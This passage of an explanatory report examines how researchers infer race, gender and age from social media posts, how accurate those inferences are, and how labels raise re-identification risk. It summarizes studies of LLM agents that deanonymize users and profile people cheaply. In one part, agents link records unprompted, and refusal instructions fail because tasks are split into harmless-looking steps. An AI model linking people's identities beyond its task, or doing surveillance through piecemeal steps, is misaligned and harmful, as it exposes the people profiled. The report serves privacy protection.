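A program can give a weight to each account a user follows, much as it does with words. This works even for people who never post. It assumes that people connect with others like themselves, which is true on average but often false for a particular person. A White teacher may follow dozens of Black historians for work. Nightheron might follow nurses, gardeners and a few Spanish-speaking cooks, which could lead a program to make the same mistakes about him as his posts could. Some programs also use a person's followers, whom the person did not choose.

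Golder and colleagues list a classifier from a study of #MeToo tweets that used both text and the accounts users followed. It performed far better for White users than for Hispanic or Asian users. Alizadeh and colleagues had half of their invented accounts follow 25 news outlets, commentators, athletes, musicians and influencers. The GPT models they tested were better at guessing the gender and age of these accounts than of the rest. But only 27 of the 48 invented accounts were not suspended, which is too few to show how much difference following made.

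### How seldom researchers checked

Golder and colleagues found 67 studies, published up to May 2021, that assigned a race or ethnicity to Twitter users. Twelve had people label users by hand, 14 used census data on names or places, 24 built their own machine learning models and 17 used ready-made software. Profile pictures and names were the most common evidence. Only 45 of the 67 studies measured how well their method performed.

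Far fewer studies compared their labels with what users said about themselves. Among the 24 studies with their own models, the review mentions one that used a survey, one that matched users to voter registrations and three that extracted users' own statements from profiles or tweets. Others relied on annotators, celebrities or police mugshots.

The 2024 review, which covers 74 studies of gender and age since 2017, shows a similar pattern. Twenty-four of the studies created their own gender-labelled data. In 11 of these, annotators judged users from their pictures, names or profiles. Another 11 used automatic or partly automatic rules, such as searching for words like "mother" or looking up the user's name. If the labels in the test data come from names, a name-based program can pass the test by repeating the labels' mistakes.

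Twenty-three studies used an existing tool instead of building one, and the review describes one of these that checked the tool against gender reported in a survey. Of the ten studies that used commercial software, four did no validation and two more reported only the confidence level the software must reach before it gives an answer.

Reported accuracy ranged from 45% to 93% for race or ethnicity and from 51% to 97% for gender. These figures are dated because they mostly describe programs older than today's LLMs, and researchers calculated them in different ways on different accounts. The weak checking still matters, because an error rate measured against bad labels is unreliable even for a better model.

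### What large language models changed

LLMs removed the need for a training set. Dasanaike gave models each voter's name and county and asked them to choose a racial or ethnic category. The sample had 10,000 voters from Florida and 10,000 from North Carolina, divided equally among people who had described themselves as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian when they registered. In Florida, Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified 82% of Black voters and 73% of Asian voters, while BISG identified 49% of each group. The two methods did almost equally well for White voters. Much of the improvement came from first names, which BISG ignores.

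The results depended heavily on the model. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, identified only 49% of the Black voters in Florida. LLMs also can't infer information that a name doesn't contain. When Dasanaike asked models to infer religious sect from Lebanese voters' names, Gemini identified 97% of the Armenian Orthodox but only 12% of the Roman Catholics. Electoral rolls also contain full legal names, which many social media accounts don't.

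Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, tested how accurately models could infer age, gender (male or female) and race (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or other) as more of a user's profile was added. The 263 X users in the study all appeared to live in the United States and wrote mostly in English. With only the username and display name, GPT-5 correctly inferred gender for 94% of users and race for 69%. Accuracy for race rose to 72% when the profile text was added, 77% with one post as well and 80% with three posts. Adding the profile picture brought accuracy to 85% for race and 98% for gender. This last step used GPT-4o because the researchers' interface for GPT-5 did not accept images, so the gain comes from the change of model as well as from the picture.

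These results are less impressive than they look because trained annotators, rather than the users themselves, supplied the labels. The annotators judged gender from pronouns, first names and selfies, and race mainly from appearance in selfies. The model received much of the same evidence, so it could easily make the same mistakes. The researchers also replaced users whose profiles were ambiguous. Nightheron would not have been in the sample, so the 98% accuracy applies to people whose gender seems easy to read. The paper is also inconsistent about whether annotators labelled all 263 users or only 120.

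Alizadeh and colleagues ran a harder test, which covered gender but not race. Their survey participants had stated their own gender, and the researchers kept those with confusing profiles. Starting from a username, GPT-4o was right about gender 78% of the time and o3, another OpenAI model, 79%. We can't attribute the gap between these figures and 98% to the labels alone, because the models and the evidence also differed. But a team whose data include ordinary, half-empty accounts should expect accuracy closer to 78% than to 98%.

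Rewording the prompt or replacing the username with a link to the profile also reduced o3's accuracy on gender sharply, to as low as 59%. The model placed 90% of people in the right age band, but this is less informative than it seems, because one of the four bands ran from 25 to 64 and the median participant in the original survey was 33. The models also gave answers for invented accounts that had been suspended, where only a name and picture were visible, and were about as accurate on gender as they were for active ones. They were probably relying on names much of the time, which brings in the problems of inferring gender from names.

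LLMs are also good at combining weak hints from many posts. Under Bayes' rule, each hint multiplies the odds that a user belongs to a group. Suppose 20% of a platform's users are Hispanic, which is odds of 1 to 4. If Hispanic users are 20 times as likely as others to post in Spanish, a Spanish post raises the odds to 20 to 4, or a probability of 83%. A second hint that is three times as common among Hispanic users raises them to 60 to 4, or 94%. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the hints are independent. Nightheron's two Spanish posts are both about his grandmother's recipes, so counting them as separate evidence would overstate the certainty. An LLM does not show how it weighs such hints, and its confidence score may not reflect its accuracy.

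*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this process easier to inspect. An LLM extracts people, places, jobs and other details from each post, along with the relationships between them. The system links these details into a graph and records which post each came from. It then searches the graph for evidence about one attribute at a time, makes a guess and cites the posts behind it.

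They tested it on synthetic users with eight attributes, including age, income, birthplace and sex, and on 208 real Reddit users with 93,591 comments. For the real users, whose labels came from flair, they tested only age and sex. They did not test race on either group. The system correctly inferred sex for 88.5% of the Reddit users and age for 80.8%, even though they had removed comments that directly disclosed the answer. Giving an LLM a user's whole history worked better, but failed for seven users whose histories were too long.

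For a typical guess about sex, the system cited about 3% of the user's comments, which would be around 14 for the average user in this sample, who had 450. Given only the comments cited for age and sex, an LLM still guessed correctly 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random comments. Deleting a few posts could therefore do a lot to prevent such inferences, if the user knew which ones to delete. The same ability to gather scattered details also helps LLM agents identify people.

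| Study | Sample | Source of the labels | Accuracy for gender or sex | Accuracy for race or ethnicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dasanaike | 20,000 US voters, equal numbers of four groups | Voters themselves | Not tested | 84% (best model with name and county) |
| Yang and colleagues | 263 X users with clear profiles | Annotators | 94–98% | 69–85% |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | 1,384 survey participants on X | Users themselves | 78–79% (best-performing prompt format overall) | Not tested |
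| Khan and colleagues | 208 Reddit users | Users themselves | 88.5% | Not tested |

Of the studies discussed here, only the one by Pagan and colleagues checks race inferred from ordinary posts against what users themselves report. It inferred race from single posts, with the poor recall for Black users described earlier. Newer models may well do better, but none of these papers gives an error rate for inferring race from a full posting history.

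### Why most labels for a small group can be wrong

Suppose a team classifies 10,000 users, 500 of whom belong to a certain ethnic group. Its software correctly identifies 80% of the group, or 400 people. It also mislabels 5% of the other 9,500 users as members, which is 475 people. Only 400 of the 875 users labeled as members belong to the group, a precision of 46%, even though the software classifies 94% of all users correctly.

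In general, if p is the group's share of users, r is the recall and f is the share of other users who wrongly get the label, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

At the same error rates, the smaller the group, the larger the share of people labeled as members who don't belong to it. To reach 90% precision here without losing recall, the software could mislabel at most 44 of the 9,500 other users, or about 0.5%.

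Testing on equal-sized groups makes this problem hard to see. If the team tried the same software on 500 members of the group and 500 other people, it would label 425 people as members, 400 of them correctly, a precision of 94%. Dasanaike's equal-sized groups are useful for comparing recall, but precision for the smaller groups would be lower among real voters.

Wrong labels also make any comparison between groups less accurate. Suppose 40% of the group's members and 20% of everyone else report trouble getting a doctor's appointment, and the software's mistakes are unrelated to their answers. The figure would be about 29% among accounts with the label and about 20% among the rest. The measured difference would be less than half the real one, and the team might conclude that the problem is minor.

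The total is easier to correct than the individual labels. The correction described in the previous section gives (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05, the group's true share. Software that is wrong about most of the people it labels can therefore still support a good estimate of the group's size if the team knows its error rates, but it would be a very poor way to choose whom to send a message.

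Training can make misclassification worse, because a model trained on few examples of a group learns to favour the majority. Golder and colleagues describe two studies that tried training on balanced data. Overall accuracy fell from 83% to 41% in one and from 84% to 68% in the other, because much of the original accuracy had come from favouring the largest group.

### Error rates in a study of 19,924 scholars

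The best evidence on whom name-based tools misclassify comes from a survey by Lockhart, King and Munsch. They emailed the 139,882 addresses they found for people who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 people, or 14%, took the survey. It asked about gender, with options for non-binary people and for self-description, and asked separately whether the person was transgender. It also asked about race, national origin, sexuality, disability, parents' education and name changes. They then ran the published names through four tools that infer gender and four that infer race, and compared the results with the survey answers.

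Genderize.io, the most popular tool for inferring gender, was wrong about 4.6% of the people it labelled, but it misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men.

| Group | Share misgendered by genderize.io |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone with a label | 4.6% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender people | 57% |
| Non-binary people | 100% |

The error rate for non-binary people follows from the tool's design, which offers only "male" and "female". This design also accounts for most of the errors for transgender people, many of whom are non-binary. Among transgender men, the error rate was 8%. The rate for Chinese women is high because English-language journals write Chinese names in Latin letters without tone marks, so a typically masculine name and a typically feminine one can both become "Wei Zhang". The original characters would have helped to distinguish the two names, but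 they are no longer in the database.

The best tool for inferring race misclassified 14% of people. The researchers counted a label as right if it matched any of the categories a person had chosen. Even by this generous standard, the tool misclassified between 55% and 80% of people in each of several groups, including Black, Middle Eastern or North African, and Filipino scholars. The rate was under 10% for White, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese scholars.

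Black scholars with a parent who had a PhD were more likely to be labeled correctly than those whose parents had not gone to college, but among Indian scholars the reverse was true. A single adjustment for each race would not remove these differences within groups. A study of class among Black academics, for example, would still miss more of those from less educated families.

The exact error rates won't apply to social media, because the sample consists of academics who answered an email, and published names are more formal than usernames. Lockhart and colleagues expect the rates for particular groups, such as Chinese women, to be more stable across populations than the overall rate. Raising the confidence threshold to 99% did not remove the large differences between groups, so a team can't solve the problem by keeping only high-confidence labels.

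They propose five principles. The first is to refuse to make unjustified inferences, and they think refusing is often the right answer. The second is to match the method to the question. A name shows how others may perceive someone, so it suits a study of whether editors discriminate against authors with East Asian names, but it is a poor measure of identity. The third is to build the tool for the population being studied, using knowledge of how people there choose names. The fourth is to label only groups for which the tool is accurate. The fifth is to use names only for aggregate estimates, after checking accuracy and bias in the target population.

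The last principle is the most useful for social media projects, and it is consistent with the argument for keeping only totals. The fourth is harder to accept. It would prevent many wrong labels, but it would also exclude the groups that a tool classifies poorly, including some whose disadvantages the research is meant to reveal. A team in that position should survey people instead.

### What bad labels make impossible to measure

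Testing software against annotators' labels measures only how often it agrees with the annotators, who may be much more accurate for some groups than for others. Golder and colleagues describe a study in which annotators identified race correctly for about 90% of Black and White users, but for only 45% to 60% of Hispanic and Asian users. Software that copied these annotators perfectly would score 100% and repeat all of their errors. If the researchers also drop the accounts on which annotators disagree, nobody can measure how the software performs on the people it is most likely to misclassify.

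Binary gender categories also hide errors. If the test data contain only "male" and "female", non-binary people are either absent or already mislabelled, and their error rate can't be calculated. Even when they are included, they barely affect the overall accuracy. Fewer than 1% of the scholars in the survey were non-binary, so a tool could misgender all of them and still classify 99% of the scholars correctly. O'Connor and colleagues report that all the studies in their review treated gender as binary. An "unknown" option would avoid some misgendering, but non-binary people still wouldn't be counted as a group.

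Single-race categories create a similar gap. Nightheron is Black and Hispanic. If the software labels him "Hispanic", the label is right under a generous test that accepts either category and wrong under a strict one that requires both. If the test data record only one category for him, the test can't show that the software regularly fails to identify people like him as Black. This could matter a lot to health researchers who want to know whether Black Hispanic patients fare differently from White Hispanic ones.

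Some researchers now use LLMs to label people's race. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines how models credit quotations to their authors, often took its race labels from a consensus of LLMs given the author's name. The researchers checked 200 authors by hand and found two wrong labels. This is reassuring for authors with a public record, but ordinary users have no such record against which to check a label.

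Using LLM labels to audit another LLM can also be circular, as Pagan and colleagues point out. The word associations that lead a model to label a writer as Black may also lead it to rank that writer's posts lower. The audit would then report a bias against a style of writing as a bias against a group of people. *Polarization by Default*, which used LLMs to infer users' attributes, is open to this objection. Pagan and colleagues avoided it by using attributes that people had reported in a survey.

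### The error table a project should produce

A team should test its software on people from its target population who have stated their identity and agreed to have it compared with the software's label. In an invented example, 1,000 volunteers have reported their gender, and the software labels each account "woman" or "man" or leaves it blank.

| Self-reported gender | People | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" | No label | Recall |
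| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman | 480 | 384 | 36 | 60 | 80% |
| Man | 500 | 25 | 425 | 50 | 85% |
| Non-binary | 20 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0% |
| Total | 1,000 | 418 | 468 | 114 | |
| Precision | | 92% | 91% | | |

A paper might summarise these results as "91% accurate", which is true of the 886 accounts the software labelled. But the software misgendered 16 of the 20 non-binary people and gave 12.5% of the women no label. The blank column matters because a tool can raise its apparent accuracy by leaving hard cases unlabelled.

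The table for race or ethnicity should count people in every group they choose, with another row for people who choose more than one. Where the numbers allow, the team should also break results down by gender and ethnicity together, since separate tables would have hidden the error rate for Chinese women. If the team recruits extra people from small groups, it should recalculate precision using each group's real share of the target population. Companies and bots don't answer surveys, so the team needs to check by hand how many of them the software labels as people.

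Each row needs a margin of error. With 20 non-binary volunteers, the true rate of misgendering could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Estimating a group's recall to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 people in that group, assuming the volunteers resemble its other members. They may not, because people who volunteer their usernames may have fuller profiles, which would make the software seem more accurate than it is.

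The team should publish the table with the model's name and version, the exact prompt and the date. It should repeat the test if the model, version or prompt changes, because rewording the prompt altered the results substantially in Alizadeh and colleagues' study. If a group has too few volunteers for a meaningful error rate, the team shouldn't report findings about that group from inferred labels.

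## Estimating the risk that people are identified

Demographic labels also affect how easily someone can identify the people in a dataset. Identification usually happens in one of three ways. A reader can type a quoted post into a search engine and find the account that published it. Someone who knows a few facts about an account's owner can use an inferred label to narrow down who it might be. Anyone who obtains a released dataset can join it to another one that contains names. A project may protect people against one of these but not the others, so a reviewer should estimate each risk separately.

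### Finding a quoted post by search

Ayers, Caputi and colleagues (2018), in *Don't quote me*, measured how often health researchers exposed people by quoting them. They searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for papers from 2015 and 2016 that analysed Twitter content, and examined 112 about population health. Of these, 81 quoted at least one tweet. They found at least one quoted account holder in 68 of those 81 papers (84%) by searching for the quoted words. Twenty-three papers printed a username, which made searching unnecessary. Only one paper reported getting consent to disclose identifying information.

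The 84% is a share of papers, and the share of quoted tweets that a reader could trace may be much lower. If a search finds 30% of quoted tweets, a paper that quotes five tweets has an 83% chance of exposing at least one person (1 − 0.7⁵). The 84% also reflects Twitter and its search tools as they were almost a decade ago.

Finding an account doesn't always reveal the user's name, since the account may be pseudonymous. But a paper that introduces a quotation with "a Hispanic woman wrote" attaches that label to the account for everyone who finds it. If the quotation came from nightheron, the paper would misgender him in public, and some of his followers would recognise the post without searching.

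Ayers and colleagues argue that quotations add no scientific value, because all the studies they reviewed drew conclusions about populations. This goes a little too far, because a quotation can show readers what a team counted as "anger" or "misinformation", which helps them judge the totals. But readers rarely need to see the writer's gender or ethnicity beside it.

### How a label narrows the set of possible people

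Suppose someone wants to know who writes a pseudonymous account in a city of 1,000,000 adults. The posts suggest a woman, in an age band that covers 10% of adults, with an occupation that 0.1% of them share. The expected number of people who fit is

k = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where N is the number of adults and each p is the share of them who fit one clue. Here k is 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 50. If a label then places the writer in an ethnic group that makes up 60% of the city, 30 women remain. If the group makes up 4%, only 2 remain.

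Bits are another way to express this. A clue that fits a share p of people gives log₂(1/p) bits, and each bit halves the number of candidates. Singling out one person in a million takes about 19.9 bits.

| Clue | Share of adults | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman | 50% | 1.0 |
| Age band | 10% | 3.3 |
| Occupation | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| Larger ethnic group | 60% | 0.7 |
| Smaller ethnic group | 4% | 4.6 |

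The same column therefore reduces anonymity more for members of minorities. It divides the number of candidates by 25 for a woman in the smaller group and by less than 2 for a woman in the larger one. Similarly, if 1% of adults are non-binary, a correct "non-binary" label supplies 6.6 bits of identifying information, while "woman" supplies 1 bit. A team that calculates the risk for its average user will understate it for members of minorities.

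The formula gives averages, and some people will be more exposed than average. Under the same assumptions, a woman in the smaller group has about a 14% chance that nobody else in the city shares her combination of traits. For a woman in the larger group, the chance is practically zero.

Multiplying the shares is valid only if the traits are independent, and they often aren't. The accurate method uses each clue's share among the people who fit the earlier clues. Suppose the occupation is night nursing and 90% of night nurses are women. Of the 100 night nurses in the right age band, 90 would be women and 10 men, instead of 50 of each. A correct "man" label would then supply 3.3 bits of information about nightheron instead of 1. Dependence can also make members of a group harder to single out than the simple product suggests, as when an ethnic group makes up 4% of the city but 20% of its night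 nurses.

A gender label seldom identifies anyone without other precise facts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of the US population. Most of that identifying information comes from the postcode and date of birth, and gender adds only about one bit. The label matters most when other clues have already narrowed the candidates to a handful. An employer who suspects that nightheron works at its hospital can search a staff list instead of a whole city. If three of its 40 night nurses are men, the label "man" reduces the suspects from 40 to three.

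### What a label reveals when it may be wrong

Inferred labels are less informative than the table implies because some of them are wrong. Before the software labels the writer, each of the 50 women of the right age and occupation has a 2% chance of being the writer. Two of them belong to the smaller ethnic group. With the error rates from the previous section's example (80% recall, and 5% of everyone else wrongly labelled as members), a label for this group would be right 40% of the time. If the software labels the writer as a member, the two women in the group share that 40%, so each has a 20% chance of being the writer. The other 48 have a 1.25% chance each. With the same error rates, a label for the larger group would be right 96% of the time, but it would raise the chance for each of its 30 members only from 2% to 3.2%.

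A label that is wrong more often than right can thus lead a careful searcher to consider two women ten times as likely to be the writer. A careless searcher would treat the label as certain and consider only those two, and in this example would be looking at the wrong people 60% of the time. Misclassification may hide the real writer while directing suspicion at people who had nothing to do with the account.

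### Joining a released dataset to another

A released dataset can contain many more clues than age, occupation and ethnicity. Removing the names does not make it anonymous if another source links some of the same details to names. Two well-known examples are the film ratings that Netflix released for a research contest and the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave both datasets to LLM agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a task in many steps.

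The Netflix test used a sample of 1,000 customers and a noisy fragment of each one's record: a few films, with some of the ratings and dates changed. The agent had to find the record each fragment came from. With only two films, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for a method that researchers designed for this dataset in 2008. Claude 4.5 succeeded 53% of the time, and its results varied a lot between samples. With eight films, both models and the older method were right at least 97% of the time. However, every fragment had a match among the 1,000 records, which a real searcher could not assume.

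The AOL test had no list of candidates. From about 1.6 million search histories, Ko and colleagues selected 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and let an agent search the web. The agent named 10 people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because they chose histories with promising clues, the test shows that such identification is possible but not how common it would be.

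Their third experiment is more relevant to a team that analyses labelled data with an LLM. They created pairs of invented ten-record tables, one anonymous and one not, with exactly one person in both. When asked an ordinary analysis question, Claude 4.5 still identified the matching person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. When asked to find a specific person in the anonymous table, the models succeeded in 98% and 85% of cases. Real tables are much larger and messier, but an analyst who gives an agent a file of labelled posts and a staff list might still receive a name without asking for one.

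### What LLM agents have changed

The work needed to identify pseudonymous users used to protect most of them. An investigator could have read nightheron's posts, listed the clues and compared them with hospital websites, but few people had reason to spend days doing so. With AI agents, this now takes much less time and effort.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* tested its web-searching agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%) from summaries of their posts that left out names, links and usernames, for a few dollars each. It named the wrong person for 25 and mostly gave no answer for the rest. These users had not hidden their identities and probably revealed more in their posts than nightheron does. The agent correctly named only 9 of 36 Reddit users who discussed their careers,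 probably because their posts were more generic.

In the same paper, the researchers also searched in the opposite direction, from a person's LinkedIn profile to their Hacker News account. With 1,000 candidate accounts, the LLM method found 68% of the accounts at 90% precision. With 89,000 candidates, it still found 55%. An older method that compared listed attributes, such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%. Identifying someone in the larger pool requires about 6.5 more bits of information, which most people's posts evidently contained, so being one of many users offers little protection. How much a person has posted matters more. When the researchers split Reddit users' film comments into two profiles, they could rematch 3% of the users whose profiles had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more, again at 90% precision.

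Once someone knows a person's name, they can use an agent to quickly find out more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that starts from a person's full name and main affiliation, so it doesn't have to unmask them first. They tested it on 30 computer scientists who had consented. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found an average of 96 facts per person in about 21 minutes, for under $3, and 93% of the facts were correct. Human experts found 15 facts, all correct, in about 18 minutes. A version using GPT-4o found 70 facts in about 5 minutes. The abstract gives the agent's time as less than 10 minutes, which doesn't hold for the Gemini version.

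Computer scientists have unusually full public records, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 30 volunteers from various occupations, who checked the results and found about 92% of the facts correct. For one participant, the agent used the locations and restaurants in a series of harmless posts to work out that person's weekly commute, family home location and rough level of wealth.

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents matched professional investigators, at one-eighteenth of the cost, in answering intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts. The agents occasionally found evidence of affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses. According to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (*AI 已经能开盒所有人*, 2026), three investigators and the agent worked on 88 questions about seven volunteers. The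 investigators scored 55% on average after about four hours, at a cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, and with more time it scored 78% for $70. The sample was small, and the investigators worked only online, without the interviews and visits they might normally use.

According to 爱范儿, the agent also wrote long dossiers on about 140 people for roughly $100 each. Of the 89 who rated their own dossiers, 97% found at least one mistake, though the average accuracy score was 8.2 out of 10. One dossier mistook a family cat's Facebook account for the volunteer's sister. Raters thought 13% of the false statements they assessed could cause serious harm. The agent also linked at least one volunteer to a pseudonymous account they had used for a long time. An employer who knew nightheron's real name could use a similar search to find his posts.

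None of these results shows how much a gender or ethnicity label contributes to identification. Ko and colleagues did not measure it, the main experiments by Chen and colleagues don't isolate gender or ethnicity, and the abstract by Paleka and colleagues reports no such test. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* left descriptions such as "Male, 40s" in its profiles because they were too broad to identify anyone on their own, and its main experiments don't compare results with and without them. The closest evidence comes from the AOL histories, where Ko and colleagues observe that in some cases a job or institution identified a person only in combination with distinctive local or demographic details. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, but it is based on only a few cases.

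Labels might add little to the ability of an agent to identify someone if it has already read hundreds of their posts, because it can guess their gender and ethnicity itself. The labels are probably more useful to people who have only the labelled file, or who want to sort thousands of accounts by label and choose whom to investigate.

### Altered quotations

Changing the words of a quotation defeats a search for the exact phrase but is less effective against a search by meaning. The LLM methods in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* compare summaries of what people wrote, so they don't need matching words. Those methods were used on whole posting histories, so their success rates don't apply to a single paraphrased sentence. But a paraphrase that keeps the unusual details is easy to recognise. If a paper reported that "a night nurse came home to find that her husband had burnt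 the rice again", Nightheron's followers would know whose post it was, and an agent might find it too.

Leaving out the rice, the husband and the night shift would protect him much better but would leave little to quote. A team that needs the details should ask the writer for permission and show them the passage. Otherwise it should search for the altered passage on the platform and with a web-connected LLM before publishing, and tell readers that it changed the wording.

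### Group totals and minimum cell sizes

Readers may learn about individuals by comparing tables, even if a team publishes only totals, with no quotations to search for or individual labels to look up. Suppose a team reports that 12 of the 30 Hispanic nurses in its data wrote about burnout, and a month later, after one nurse has deleted her account, that 11 of 29 did. Anyone who knows who left can tell that she wrote about burnout. Readers can also learn about individuals from a single total. If a team reports that all six Hispanic nurses on a ward wrote about burnout, a reader who knows the ward learns that each of them did.

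Differential privacy, which adds random noise to results, limits what such comparisons reveal. The noise is large enough that adding or removing one person makes little difference to the probability of any published result. For a simple count, a team can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 0.5, the average error is 2, which hardly affects a count of 300 but makes a count of 3 useless. Each further table weakens the protection, so the team has to set a limit on the total ε for all its publications.

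A simpler precaution is a minimum cell size, a rule against publishing any figure based on fewer than a certain number of people. *Demographics in Social Media Data for Public Health Research* (Cesare, Grant and colleagues, 2017) shows why aggregated results need one. Because disclosing people's group membership can help others identify them, the researchers displayed only aggregated results and controlled access to their data. But they also calculated the share of women among people tweeting about food poisoning in each US county. Their 33,208 users averaged about ten per county, and many rural counties probably had only one or two. In a county with one user, the share of women is either 0% or 100%, so publishing it would reveal that user's gender label.

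A minimum of ten users would prevent this, although ten is a convention, not a proven threshold. The minimum also has to apply to figures that readers can work out by subtraction. If a table shows 50 night nurses and 48 who are not Hispanic, readers can tell that 2 are Hispanic even if the table leaves that figure out. The team also needs to allow for wrong labels, because at the 46% precision in the previous section's example, only about five of every ten accounts labelled as members of a group would belong to it.

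Minimum cell sizes affect small groups most, and these may be the groups a study was meant to make visible. Merging these groups into "other" protects their members but hides any disadvantage they face. Covering a larger area or a longer period is usually better, because it raises the count without removing the group from the results.

Neither rule protects posts that a team releases along with its tables. A related standard, k-anonymity, requires each record to match at least k − 1 others on a list of attributes such as age and gender. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* points out that k-anonymity and differential privacy were designed for structured databases and do not account for LLM attacks on free text. Ten users with identical demographic labels are easy to tell apart if the file also contains their posts. Publishing only totals also doesn't prevent harm to a whole group.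 Cesare and colleagues warn that revealing a group's attitudes and behaviour online can invite biased treatment of its members.

### Deleting individual labels

If a team deletes its labels and all backups after counting them, a later leak or court order can't expose the labels. Deletion also prevents colleagues from reusing them for a purpose that no ethics board has reviewed. For most projects that need only totals, deletion has few drawbacks, and the main one is that nobody can recheck the individual labels. The team can still document its error rates by keeping test data from volunteers who agreed to this.

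But deleting the labels doesn't remove the posts, and anyone who has the posts can ask an LLM to infer much the same labels again. Publishing the exact prompt makes this slightly easier, but withholding it would offer little protection because anyone can write a similar one. The team should therefore also delete its copy of the usernames and posts when it no longer needs them, or at least store them separately from any results.

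Users who delete their own posts face a similar problem. Chen and colleagues note that archives and mirror sites can keep copies long after the original is gone, and that universities, employers and other organisations publish much of the information about a person. Deletion can still help. Some of their volunteers used the agent's findings to send erasure requests and got both the original pages and the copies removed.

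### Restricted access

Some data are valuable only in a form that identifies people. When a study links survey answers to tweets, for instance, the text of a tweet can lead to the respondent's account. Sloan, Jessop and colleagues draw on three such studies in *Linking Survey and Twitter Data* to discuss consent, disclosure, security and archiving. Such data should stay in a secure system, where approved researchers can analyse them but not download them. This prevents strangers from joining the file to other data, but an approved researcher could still recognise a neighbour, or an intruder could steal the file.

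LLM agents add a further risk inside the secure system because they may link records without being asked. Ko and colleagues tried instructing the agent not to do this. For ordinary analysis questions, the instruction reduced the rate at which Claude 4.5 linked people from 77% to 7%, while its success at the task fell only from 97% to 92%. When the request named a person to find, linking fell from 98% to 3%, but task success also fell, from 99% to 45%.

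Chen and colleagues had much less success with a similar defence. They instructed four models to refuse privacy-invading tasks, but the models almost never did, probably because the profiling agent splits the work into small steps that look harmless individually, such as scoring a search result or extracting facts from a page. An instruction can therefore help prevent accidents by honest analysts, but it won't stop someone who wants to identify people. It is safer not to give an agent both the labelled file and a list of names.

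### Testing a release on volunteers

A team that plans to release data can test the risk by recruiting volunteers from the population it studies, preparing their data exactly as it would for release, and having someone outside the team try to identify the volunteers with current LLM agents. Running the test with and without the demographic labels would also measure how much the labels add to the risk, separately for small and large groups.

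If the tester identifies none of 100 volunteers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 300 people in a release of 10,000. If only five of the volunteers belong to a small ethnic group, the rate for that group could be as high as about 45% even though none of them were identified. The result also applies only to the agents used in the test. Because a release is permanent, the team should assume that later agents will do better.

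## Judging the effect on how people present themselves

A project that never identifies anyone can still interfere with how people present themselves. Most people show different sides of themselves to different audiences. Nightheron tells his followers about his husband but not his employer, and his patients don't know about his grandmother's recipes. Social media makes this harder because friends, relatives and colleagues may all read the same profile, a problem researchers call context collapse. A user can respond by listing several identities side by side or leaving some out.

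### What people choose to state

*A Method to Analyze Multiple Social Identities in Twitter Bios* (Pathak, Madani and Joseph, 2021) reports that 47% of a random sample of accounts had blank profile text, compared with 27% of accounts matched to US voter records. Many people never bother to fill in their profile, so a team that sees only a blank can't tell which users left out their gender or ethnicity on purpose. Users who did write something often described themselves indirectly, through what they loved, did or supported.

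Choi, Romero and Jurgens (2024), in *Profile update*, studied 283,793 Twitter users who changed their profile once between April 2020 and April 2021, adding a single identity. About 60,000 added pronouns, 16,500 an ethnicity or nationality and 3,800 an LGBTQ+ identity. They then posted roughly 20% to 40% more tweets in language typical of that identity, relative to similar users who had changed their profiles without adding one. For many people, then, stating an identity is part of a wider change in how they present themselves, and they choose when to make it.

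These users did not receive more offensive replies afterwards, and neither did sexual and gender minorities. This does not mean that exposing people's identities is harmless, because the users in the study chose when to disclose and what words to use, and anyone who expected abuse could stay silent. The researchers matched users on followers and activity, but not on how welcoming those followers were.

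### Four ways a label can do harm

A wrong label contradicts what a person says about themselves. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, cites a test of face software on Twitter users whose profiles contained words such as "wife" or "dad". The software failed to recognise 18% of the apparent women as female and 14% of the apparent men as male. The word search may have caused some of these errors, since it could have mistaken "my husband" for a man's description of himself. Keyes also cites research in which being misgendered by other people lowered self-esteem and led people to expect rejection. A wrong label from software may hurt less than an insult from a colleague, but a trans man who sees a billboard switch to dresses as he approaches (Keyes's example) will probably realise that it has classified him as a woman.

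A correct label can harm someone who had withheld that information. Choi and colleagues trained software to recognise the language of people who state a given identity, then ran it on posts from the months before and after each user's profile change. If someone added "they/them" in March, the software also scored their posts from February. The researchers needed those scores to measure the change, and they reported only group results. But an employer with similar software could have used it in February to guess what the user had not yet told anyone. The guess would often have been poor, but the employer's suspicion could still have caused the user trouble.

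**When a category scheme has no place for a person**, every available label is inadequate. In *We're not all construction workers*, Lutz and Aragon (2024) interviewed 19 Latinx TikTok users in the United States and asked which census race category they used and how they described their own race. Nine used "White", but only two of them included "White" in their own descriptions. The other seven called themselves Latino, Mexican or mestizo, among other terms. Software that labelled those seven "White" would match their census forms but still misdescribe them.

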